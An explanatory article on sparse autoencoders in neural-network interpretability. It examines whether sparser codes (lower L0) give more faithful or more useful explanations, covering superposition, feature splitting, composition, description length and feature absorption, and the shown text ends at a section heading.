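# Sparsity and the quality of explanations of neural networks: does using fewer active units give a more faithful or more useful account?

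## What are active units, and why were fewer expected to explain more?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, and each layer represents the input as a list of numbers called an activation. In a language model, the list has hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word). Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, often explain an activation by rewriting it as a weighted sum of a few items, called latents or units, from a large learned dictionary. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns the dictionary from the first network's activations. A unit is active on an input if its weight is not zero, and L0 (read "L-zero") is the number of active units, usually averaged over many inputs.

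A lower L0 means a sparser explanation. In much of the work on SAEs, researchers have treated sparser explanations as better, as long as the sum still comes close to the original activation. But "better" can mean more faithful or more useful, and the evidence for each differs.

An explanation is faithful if it is true to what the network represents and computes. This means that its latents match concepts the network encodes, and that changing a latent changes the output as the explanation predicts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, stresses the second condition because a classifier can often detect a concept in an activation even though the network doesn't use it. An explanation is useful if it helps a person understand something or improves the result of some task. An explanation can be faithful without being useful, or the reverse. For example, a full list of the numbers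 in the raw activation is perfectly faithful but helps nobody. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe SAEs that find concepts which predict whether readers will click on a headline, and these concepts are useful whether or not the language model relies on them.

### Activations, features and superposition

A single neuron, which is one number in the list, occasionally corresponds to one concept, but more often it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call a latent monosemantic if it fires for only one coherent concept.

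Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation in which a feature (a concept or property that the network itself represents) corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, not to a neuron. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. For example, the sum at the token "Canada" might contain directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *Sparse but Wrong*).

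A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks. They trained one to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same toy model, notes that the directions can stay at right angles only as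 long as the represented features do not outnumber the dimensions.

Overlap causes interference. To read off the strength of a feature, one takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction (assumed here to have length 1), and the result is

reading of feature i = strength of i + Σ (overlap of i with j) × (strength of j),

where the sum runs over all the other features j. If few features are present at once, most terms of the sum are zero and the reading is nearly right. If many are present, it is swamped. A neuron is a direction too, one of the axes of the space, and it overlaps with the directions of many features, which would explain why it responds to so many different things.

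All this rests on the hypothesis that real networks use superposition. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy models and said it was very unclear how far their results would carry over. Still, the hypothesis gave researchers a definite goal, which was to find the directions and identify the few that make up each activation.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE tries to do both at once. It takes an activation x and computes

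z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E has one row for each latent, b and c are vectors of learned constants, and σ is a function that sets some of the results to zero, in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero. What comes out is the code z, the list of latent weights. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each weight by that latent's decoder direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction x̂. The width of the SAE is the number of latents, and it usually exceeds the number of dimensions of x several times over. Training adjusts E, D, b and c so as to make this quantity small over many activations:

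‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and the sum that replaces it. The second is the penalty that keeps the code sparse. It uses L1, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, although L0, the number of nonzero weights, would be the more obvious choice. L0 changes only in jumps, so it can't guide training that proceeds by small steps, and finding the sparsest exact code for a given dictionary is NP-hard in general. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) describes L1 as the closest convex substitute, which standard methods can minimise. Unlike L0, L1 increases with the size of each weight, so the penalty also shrinks the weights of latents that ought to be active.

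In a small example of how the equations work, the activation is x = (2, 2, 3), the dictionary has four latents in three dimensions, and the constants are omitted.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Sparser code | Denser code | Dot product with x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) | 3 | 0 | 3.67 |

Three times latent 4 is (2, 2, 1) and twice latent 3 is (0, 0, 2), so together they give x = (2, 2, 3) exactly. This code has an L0 of 2. If latent 4 stands for "country" and latent 3 for "starts with C", the explanation of this activation is "country, strength 3; starts with C, strength 2". The denser code also reconstructs x exactly, but with three active latents. The sparser code has the lower L1 too, since its weights add up to 5 rather than 7.

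The last column of the table is what a crude encoder would compute, one whose rows simply copy the decoder directions. All four numbers are positive, so ReLU alone would leave all four latents active. Three other choices of σ cut the number down more directly:

- TopK keeps the k largest results on each input and sets the others to zero. With k = 2 it keeps latents 3 and 4, the right pair.
- BatchTopK keeps the k × b largest results across a batch of b inputs, so that L0 is k on average while one input may use more latents than another.
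- JumpReLU gives a latent a threshold and passes a result on unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, and as zero if it does not. A threshold of 2.5 would also keep latents 3 and 4 here.

Researchers have to choose a target L0 whether they use TopK, BatchTopK, L1 or JumpReLU. TopK and BatchTopK let them set it directly, while L1 and JumpReLU require them to tune a coefficient in the loss until L0 reaches the target.

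The crude encoder picks the right latents in this example but gives them weights of 3.67 and 3 instead of the true 3 and 2. This error comes from the interference described above. Latents 3 and 4 overlap by 1/3, so each reading includes a third of the other latent's strength. A trained encoder can correct some of this error through its learned weights and constants, but it is limited to one multiplication and a threshold.

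### Why a short sum should be a better one

Good reconstruction alone does not determine which dictionary to use. For example, a network might have two features, "cat" and "car", whose directions are the two axes of a plane, with only one feature present at a time. Its activations then lie on the axes, such as (3, 0) for a cat and (0, 2) for a car. A dictionary made of the two axes needs one active latent for each activation. Turning both dictionary directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), gives a dictionary that reproduces the activations just as exactly but needs two active latents for each. The activation (3, 0) is 2.12 times the first direction minus 2.12 times the second, and (0, 2) is 1.41 times each. In general, applying any rotation R to the dictionary D and rotating the code z back leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because Dz = (DR)(Rᵀz).

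The number of active latents does change, from one for the original axes to two at every angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees. For the cat, L1 rises from 3 to 4.24 at 45 degrees. (Weights can't be negative with ReLU, but the comparison comes out the same if each dictionary also contains the opposite directions.) Elhage and colleagues remark that cat and car look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. The directions at 45 degrees are these mixtures, up to sign, and requiring a sparse code excludes them. This is the main reason for expecting sparsity to make an explanation more faithful.

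It depends heavily on the data, however. If cats and cars always appeared together and at equal strength, every activation would lie on the diagonal. The turned dictionary would then need one latent and the true axes would need two, so sparsity would select the mixture. Zhao notes more generally that, without some further assumption, training on reconstruction can't be relied on to separate two features that always occur together.

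So the argument assumes that only a few features are present at a time, and there is good reason to think this is true. As Peng and colleagues put it, a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. Most text, for example, is not about the Byzantine Empire. The toy models also support the assumption. Those small networks put features in superposition only when the features were rare, so if real networks use superposition heavily, their features are presumably rare too. A code with few active latents would then match how the activations were produced.

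This reason favours having about as many active latents as there are features present, not as few as possible, although people have sometimes drawn the stronger conclusion. If a typical activation contains about 30 features, the matching code has about 30 active latents, or an L0 of about 30. Reducing the number from 300 to 30 would then bring the explanation closer to the network, but reducing it from 30 to 3 would move it further away.

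The remaining reason is that people can use a shorter description more easily. Elhage and colleagues value a description in separate parts because it allows people to reason about a network without holding all of it in their heads, and this only works if few parts matter on a given input. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested in *SAEBench* how well small groups of latents isolate a concept. They reported mainly on groups of 20, as a practical size for analysis by hand. Human raters also tend to find sparse latents easier to interpret than single neurons. But this is an argument for usefulness, not faithfulness, because a short list can be easy to read and still misdescribe the network.

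### When is the sparsest code the only one?

The rotation argument compares dictionaries. Even with the dictionary settled, one activation might have two different codes that are equally sparse, and then it would be hard to call either of them the explanation. Mathematicians worked out a condition that rules this out some twenty years before anybody trained an SAE on a language model. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two different dictionary directions, that is, the largest absolute value of their cosine. If an activation has a code with

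L0 < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then every other code for that activation has more active latents. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits the result to Donoho and colleagues in 2001 and to Donoho and Elad in 2003.

To prove this, suppose two different codes give the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of dictionary directions that adds up to zero. Directions that overlap by at most μ can only cancel out if there are at least 1 + 1/μ of them. The two codes therefore have at least 1 + 1/μ active latents between them, so they cannot both have fewer than half that number.

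With μ = 0.15, the right-hand side is (1 + 6.67)/2, or 3.83, so the guarantee covers at most three active units. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same condition to network representations, written as μ < 1/(2K − 1), where K is the number of active units. This gives the same answer, because μ must be below 0.2 for three units and below 0.143 for four.

The figure of 0.15 comes from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a test bed of artificial activations built to resemble those of a language model, with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Because 0.15 is the average of each feature's largest overlap with any other, the true μ is at least that high. The guarantee therefore covers at most three active features, while an average of 34 are active at once, more than ten times as many.

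No arrangement of the directions could meet the condition at an L0 of 34. Bruckstein and colleagues give a lower limit on μ for m directions in n dimensions, √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the limit is about 0.035, so the condition covers at most 14 active units in any dictionary of this size.

A code with more than three active units may still be the only one that sparse, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It describes the worst case, in which all the overlaps add up. The four latents in the table above have μ = 2/3, which gives a limit of 1.25, so the guarantee covers only a single active latent. Yet the code with two active latents was the only one that sparse for the activation (2, 2, 3). The activation (2, 2, 0) has two sparsest codes if negative weights are allowed: twice latent 1 plus twice latent 2, and three times latent 4 minus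 latent 3.

Bruckstein and colleagues ran a larger test. They drew 200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with μ = 0.424, so the condition again guaranteed recovery only for codes with one active unit. They then generated sparse codes, computed the resulting vectors, and tried to recover the codes from them with two standard algorithms. Both succeeded with up to 26 active units. For random directions, the true limit can therefore be far above the guaranteed one. It is less clear how far this applies to SAEs, because the directions they learn are not random.

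Trained dictionaries may not meet this condition. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, restate it for SAE dictionaries and find that the directions do not move towards right angles unless training includes a penalty that encourages it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, cite earlier work which found that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions. The overlap of such a pair is close to 1 in absolute value, so the guarantee holds only up to a limit of about one active unit.

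The theorem also assumes that the dictionary is known and the reconstruction is exact. An SAE usually reconstructs with some error, and then equally good codes are only guaranteed to be close to each other. For μ = 0.15 and three active units, another formula from Bruckstein and colleagues allows them to differ by as much as four times the permitted error. The SAE also has to learn its dictionary, and its one-step encoder does not search for the sparsest code. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries a second encoder can reconstruct just as accurately as the first while activating different latents on some inputs. They also report that SAEs trained twice on the same data are likely to learn different dictionaries and produce different codes.

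The theorem does support the idea behind the rotation example, that sparsity can turn a problem with infinitely many solutions into one with a single solution. But once the code is sparse enough for the solution to be unique, the theorem gives no reason to lower L0 further.

### From image patches to language models

The hope that sparse codes would reveal meaningful parts began with research on vision. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a program to learn a dictionary for sparsely encoding small patches of natural photographs. Although edges were not built into the program, it learned short edges at various places and angles, much like the patterns that cells in the brain's first visual area respond to.

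Engineers had a more practical reason to like sparsity, since sparser representations tended to give better results. Bruckstein and colleagues recount that the image format JPEG-2000 compresses many pictures better than the older JPEG partly because its building blocks describe them more sparsely, and that sparser representations also repeatedly improved the removal of noise and blur. Engineers could check such results by counting bits or looking at the picture, but there is no such easy test for an explanation of a neural network.

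Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for images followed in the early 2010s, including the TopK version, and Peng and colleagues note that these also found edges. When Elhage and colleagues described superposition in 2022, they related it to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that recovers sparse signals from few measurements. The tools for undoing superposition therefore already existed. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer language model. According to the paper's summary, the SAE decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Early SAEs had latents for Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, for example, where the neurons had responded to mixtures of unrelated inputs. Others soon scaled the method up to the large models of the time.

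### The sparsity–reconstruction curve

New SAE designs followed quickly, and their inventors needed a way to show that one was better than another. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, but the two quantities in the training loss are easy to measure, so they became the standard for comparison.

A researcher draws a sparsity–reconstruction curve by training the same kind of SAE several times with different settings of k or λ, then plotting each one's reconstruction quality against its L0. Allowing more active latents nearly always improves the reconstruction, so the curve shows a trade-off with no natural best point. To compare this design with another, the researcher draws a second curve, and the design that reconstructs better at the same L0 is judged better.

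Reconstruction quality may be the squared error from the loss. It may also be a measure of how well the language model still works when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. Karvonen and colleagues use a score of the latter sort, the loss recovered:

(H* − H₀)/(H − H₀)

H is the model's normal error in predicting the next token, H* is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with the original activation, and a score of 0 means it predicts no better than with zeros. They advise comparing designs at L0 values from 20 to 200, the range in which earlier work had found the most interpretable latents.

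The curve is a reasonable check for one kind of unfaithfulness, because an SAE that reconstructs badly has left out part of what the network represents. Karvonen and colleagues call a good curve necessary but not sufficient. In their thought experiment, a dictionary of unlimited width could hold a separate latent for every activation that ever occurs. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1 but give no insight.

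Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object to a different assumption, that L0 can be set freely. These plots imply that any sufficiently low L0 is as legitimate as any other, and that at each L0 the dictionary that reconstructs better is the better one. But in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments on artificial data with known features, the plots could rank a correct dictionary below a wrong one when L0 was low.

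## Does a lower count of active units mean a simpler description?

L0 counts only the active latents, not all the latents in the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Two of them had almost the same L0, 43.8 and 43.9, but one dictionary had 6,144 latents and the other had 98,304. By L0, the two explanations are almost equally simple, but someone trying to understand the larger dictionary would have sixteen times as many latents to study.

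The extreme case is a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation, which Karvonen and colleagues describe in a thought experiment. It reconstructs perfectly with an L0 of 1, so no real SAE could beat it on a sparsity–reconstruction curve, yet it is only a lookup table. We can describe a latent only by the passage it belongs to, and understanding that passage doesn't help with the next one, because their codes share no latents.

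In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) calculate how large the table would be for GPT-2. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and passages of 128 tokens, it needs 50,257¹²⁸ entries, one for each possible passage. That number is about 600 digits long, so nobody will train such an SAE. But they point out that choosing SAEs for low L0 and good reconstruction pushes towards fewer active latents from an ever wider dictionary.

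### Three attributes with ten values each

Suppose a network processes objects that each have one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten sizes, and that these attributes vary independently. One dictionary could have a latent for each value, such as "red" or "circle", while another could have a latent for each combination, such as "small red circle".

| | Separate latents | Composed latents |
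|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 30 | 1,000 |
| Latents active on each object (L0) | 3 | 1 |
| Bits needed to name the object | 3 × log₂ 10 ≈ 10 | log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 |
| Latents that involve red | 1 | 100 |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If objects have three attributes with ten possible values each, identifying one of the thousand possible objects takes about ten bits, whether the description lists the three attributes separately or names the combination as a whole. Using one unit per combination instead of one per attribute value cuts L0, the number of active units, from three to one, but the description is no shorter and the dictionary grows from 30 units to 1,000.

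The composed dictionary also loses the structure that objects share. A red circle and a red square both activate "red" in the separate dictionary, but they activate two unrelated latents in the composed one, so a reader has to discover that 100 of the 1,000 latents all represent red objects. The composed dictionary has no latent for a combination that never came up in training, while the separate one can describe it with latents it already has.

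Which dictionary is more faithful depends on the network. If the network represents colour, shape and size along separate directions, the first dictionary contains its features and the composed dictionary contains none of them. If the network has a thousand unrelated directions, one for each kind of object, only the composed dictionary contains its features. The composed dictionary has the lower L0 in both cases, so its lower L0 is not evidence for either kind of network.

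### Splitting

Researchers first noticed latents in trained SAEs becoming narrower as the dictionary grew. Bricken and colleagues found that a small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger SAE trained on the same model had three. One fired on letters in base64 text, one on digits, and the third on base64 that encoded readable text. They called this feature splitting. Splitting also depends on L0. Researchers who looked for latents that detect a word's first letter found more splitting in SAEs with a low L0.

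Splitting a latent does little harm if the network itself treats the cases differently and a reader can still see that the new latents belong together. The base64 latents meet the first condition. After a single digit, the model predicts something other than a digit, because the tokeniser would have merged two digits in a row into one token. The latent for digits reflects this and the old general latent did not, so Bricken and colleagues learned something true about the model from the larger dictionary.

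The letter P is a harder case. Bricken and colleagues found dozens of latents that fire on the token "P" at the start of a word, each in a different context. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite this as undesirable splitting, which uses up the dictionary without explaining any more. Bricken and colleagues thought that the network had many features for P, with different effects on its predictions, and that small dictionaries had merged them. Which view is right depends on whether the network's later layers read off one general "starts with P" direction. If they do, the dozens of latents hide a concept that the network uses.

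A common method for grouping the narrow latents of a split concept under a general one treats one latent as the parent of another if it is active nearly every time the other is. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show in *Tree SAE* that this produces false parent-child pairs. In one of their SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" counted as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was weakly active on those words. Another latent, with no meaning they could identify, counted as the parent of many others because it was active on 20 percent of all tokens. They also require the decoder directions of both parent and child to point towards the child's concept, which removes the false pairs in their examples.

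Splitting can also make an SAE less useful. Leask and colleagues trained simple classifiers for several concepts, then removed up to 50 of the latents most relevant to one concept to see whether this would disable its classifier without affecting the others. Larger SAEs tended to do worse at this, although the decline was not steady. All eight SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44, so L0 was a poor predictor of the difference. One plausible reason for the decline is that 50 latents cover less of a concept in a larger SAE.

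### Composition

Splitting divides a concept into narrower cases. In feature composition, one latent represents several independent features, such as "small red circle". *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) argues that the L1 penalty encourages composition. If two features often occur together, a single latent for the pair incurs a smaller penalty than two separate latents. For two features at right angles, each of strength 1, the separate latents have weights that add up to 2, while a latent pointing halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a weight of 1.41.

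*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on one of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues introduced. The network compressed four features into two dimensions. We can think of the features as two colours and two shapes, and every input had one colour and one shape. The network placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

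When the colour and the shape always had equal strength, only one of the five SAEs examined closely recovered even a single original feature. The other latents pointed roughly along the diagonals, towards pairs such as "red circle". When the strengths varied independently, almost all the SAEs learned the four pairs cleanly. In another version, where three quarters of the inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, more SAEs found the original features, but not reliably.

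A commenter on the post showed that the first two results have another explanation, which weakens what looks like strong support for Till. With equal strengths, the activations lie only on the diagonals, so the pairs are the real structure of the data and the SAEs correctly found them. Anders agreed. With independent strengths, the activations fill a square, and diagonal directions reduce L1 slightly. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weights add up to 1 on average for the original directions and to about 0.94 for the diagonals. So in the second dataset the penalty did favour the pairs, as Till had predicted, but the code was no sparser by L0, the usual count, because exact reconstruction still takes two active latents.

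The third dataset is the fairest test, because its features also appear on their own. By the same calculation, the original directions now have the lower L1, about 0.63 against 0.77 for the diagonals, so SAEs that still missed them probably got stuck in training. Till made a similar remark about the first experiment, where many of the SAEs had not found the solution with the lowest loss. The toy experiments therefore show that composition can happen and that it sometimes lowers the penalty, but they don't show how often it happens in a language model.

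### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues used two methods to look for composition in GPT-2. The first, which they call stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an added latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates something the smaller SAE already represented, so the reconstruction now includes that part twice.

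There are too many combinations to try them all, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Adding the latent usually helped if this value was below 0.7 and usually hurt if it was above. They called the first kind novel latents and the second kind reconstruction latents. The same approach worked on two SAEs for a second model, Gemma 2 2B, with a threshold of 0.4.

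The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 novel ones compared with the SAE with 768. Adding all of these to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10 percent. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features altogether, so coarse latents don't account for all of their error.

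The other latents mostly represented information that the smaller SAE already captured. When Leask and colleagues swapped them in for their counterparts, L0 almost always fell. Some had a single counterpart, as one would expect from splitting. Others were similar to several latents in the smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would be to separate latents for "blue" and "square". The larger dictionaries were sparser here partly because they recombined information that the smaller ones already contained.

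### Taking Einstein apart

The second method was the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. It approximates each latent as a sum of a small number of more basic latents, called meta-latents. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used about four meta-latents for each direction.

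Many of the results are easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems, and, less obviously, Californian cities.

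Leask and colleagues also tested the decompositions by giving GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents that made up a latent and asking it to pick that latent's description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. The four wrong options described random latents, so a rough resemblance would often have been enough to identify the right one. The meta-SAE explained 55.47 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so "scientist plus German plus famous" describes only part of the Einstein direction.

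The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. They conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of latents from smaller ones, and they attribute this to the sparsity penalty.

I find the decompositions convincing as evidence about the dictionary's geometry, less so as evidence about the network.

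Two concepts can have similar directions because the network treats them similarly, even if neither is built from smaller parts. If Einstein and Edison lead the model to predict many of the same words, their directions will overlap, and a meta-SAE will find a shared component even if the network has a single indivisible feature for each man. To show that the network composes "Einstein" from "German" and "scientist", researchers would have to change each part separately and check that the network's output changes to match.

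### Is there an atomic level?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of features exists, which a dictionary of unlimited size would find and smaller dictionaries summarise. Leask and colleagues doubt this. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units can't be broken down further. In their experiments, small dictionaries were incomplete and the units of large ones were not atomic, so no size gave both properties. Leask and colleagues remain uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

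It is also doubtful that SAEs find a unique set of basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the latents were shared. Leask and colleagues had found much closer agreement between their GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, where 94 percent of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The two figures are hard to compare because the models, widths and matching methods differ, but the lower one is hard to reconcile with the idea that every SAE finds the same units.

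A training penalty may make latents harder to decompose without changing L0. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together on GPT-2 Large, and penalised the SAE when the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct its decoder directions. Compared with an ordinary SAE with the same number of latents (20,480) and the same L0 (64), the penalty reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5 percent. It also raised an automated interpretability score from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but increased reconstruction error by 9.3 percent.

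These gains are small, and only 51.6 percent of the matched latents scored higher than their counterparts. Still, the two SAEs had the same L0 and width, so comparing those numbers would not have shown any difference between them. Levinson's examples also show that "atomic" can mean different things. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the new one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". This change splits a latent that covered either of two meanings, whereas "small red circle" requires several properties at once. The strongest penalty made the correlations worse, and Levinson suggests that it forced directions apart even where the data had shared structure. Levinson also accepts that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

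### Counting bits instead of units

If L0 misses the size of the dictionary, one remedy is to measure the whole description in bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose this under the name MDL-SAE, after the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest description that is accurate enough. They imagine sending activations to a friend in two parts, the codes and the decoder that turns them back into activations. The code for one activation must give the weight of each active latent and say which latent it is. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits for each weight, the description length of this code is at most about

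L0 × (B + log₂ D).

Each active latent takes more bits to identify in a wider dictionary. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, at 7 bits per weight, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the lookup table, which has an L0 of 1, but they multiply 7 by log₂ D, where D is the dictionary size, and the formula adds them. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits. The lookup table's description is therefore shorter than the raw activation and longer than the SAE's by about 600 bits, rather than about 12,600. The comparison also favors the SAE because it is allowed some error, explaining 93 percent of the variance.

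Description length and L0 can rank dictionaries differently when features occur together. In Ayonrinde and colleagues' toy model, two features A and B are each present or absent. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". Here they use a finer measure of description length, based on the entropy of each latent, which is the average number of bits needed to say whether it is active. The results below assume that A and B are each present in 10 percent of inputs.

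| How often A and B occur together | Latents | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 1% of inputs (independent) | A only, B only, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | A, B | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly correlated) | A only, B only, both | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The three latents always give a lower L0. They give a shorter description length only if A and B occur together in at least about 2.5 percent of inputs here. When A and B are independent, the description lengths differ by only 0.016 bits.

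With the three attributes of ten values, the measure wrongly favors the composed dictionary. The separate dictionary has 30 latents, each active a tenth of the time, for a total of 14.1 bits. The composed one has 1,000 latents, each active a thousandth of the time, for a total of 11.4 bits. Ten bits are enough for either, but adding up the entropies treats the latents as independent, so the separate dictionary's total includes extra bits to specify that a red object isn't also blue.

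Counting the size of the dictionary would correct this only on small datasets. The full description length includes the decoder, but Ayonrinde and colleagues leave that term out for large datasets because it stays fixed while the number of codes to send keeps growing. Suppose that each direction takes 5,376 bits, as a GPT-2 activation does. The 970 extra directions then add about 5.2 million bits, which a saving of 2.7 bits per object offsets after about two million objects. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs on 300 million tokens. On data of that size, the composed dictionary would give the shorter description even with the decoder included.

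A code that knows more about the structure can do better. *Structuring Sparsity* makes such a comparison for image models,

 using dictionaries whose latents come in blocks that switch on together. As *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) sets out, one then has to name only the active blocks and not each latent inside them. With 4,000 latents and 40 of them active, naming the active ones individually takes about 319 bits. If the latents come in 1,000 blocks of four, naming the ten active blocks takes about 78 bits. The number of active latents is 40 both times. In the experiments, blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions.

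Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length to select an SAE only once, on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They fixed an allowed reconstruction error, trained SAEs of various widths and L0 values that met it, rounded the weights as coarsely as the error allowed, and chose the SAE with the shortest description. Its latents looked like pen strokes, which many digits could share. Sparser, wider SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits, and denser, narrower ones had latents that looked like small fragments. Strokes are the most sensible parts of the three, but choosing the lowest L0 would have selected an SAE with memorised digits. For language models, the paper has only the arithmetic above.

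The procedure also compares only SAEs that reconstruct about equally well, because it doesn't specify how many extra bits a given reduction in error is worth. By the simple formula, at 7 bits per weight, Leask and colleagues' SAE with 6,144 latents needs about 858 bits per token and has a reconstruction error of 1.63, while the one with 98,304 latents needs about 1,035 bits and has an error of 1.14. The procedure selects the smaller SAE if the allowed error is 1.7 but excludes it if the allowed error is 1.2. Description length doesn't determine how much error is acceptable, so someone still has to decide that separately.

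## Why does the sparsity goal make a general unit miss cases it should catch?

A dictionary can have a latent for a general concept that fails to fire in some cases where the concept occurs. One latent in a published SAE fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the language model can correctly name the first letter of "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption. The general latent does not fire in some cases because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there. They trace the failure to the sparsity goal.

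### One latent in place of two

Suppose a network has a feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. "Starts with S" is the parent and "short" is the child, because the child never occurs without the parent. If we write an activation as the parent's strength followed by the child's, "sun" is (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary that matched the features would have one latent for each, and both would fire on "short".

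The following dictionary reconstructs the two words equally well with fewer active latents.

| Latent | Fires on | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | words that start with S, except "short" | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Child | "short" | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

On "sun", the parent's encoder row gives 1 and the child's gives 0, so the reconstruction is (1, 0). On "short", the parent's row gives 1 − 1 = 0 and the child's gives 1, so the reconstruction is the child's decoder direction, (1, 1). Both reconstructions are exact, but the parent's encoder now has an exception for "short", and the child's decoder direction includes the parent's. Inspecting the parent's decoder direction wouldn't reveal the problem, because that direction is correct.

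### What the exception saves

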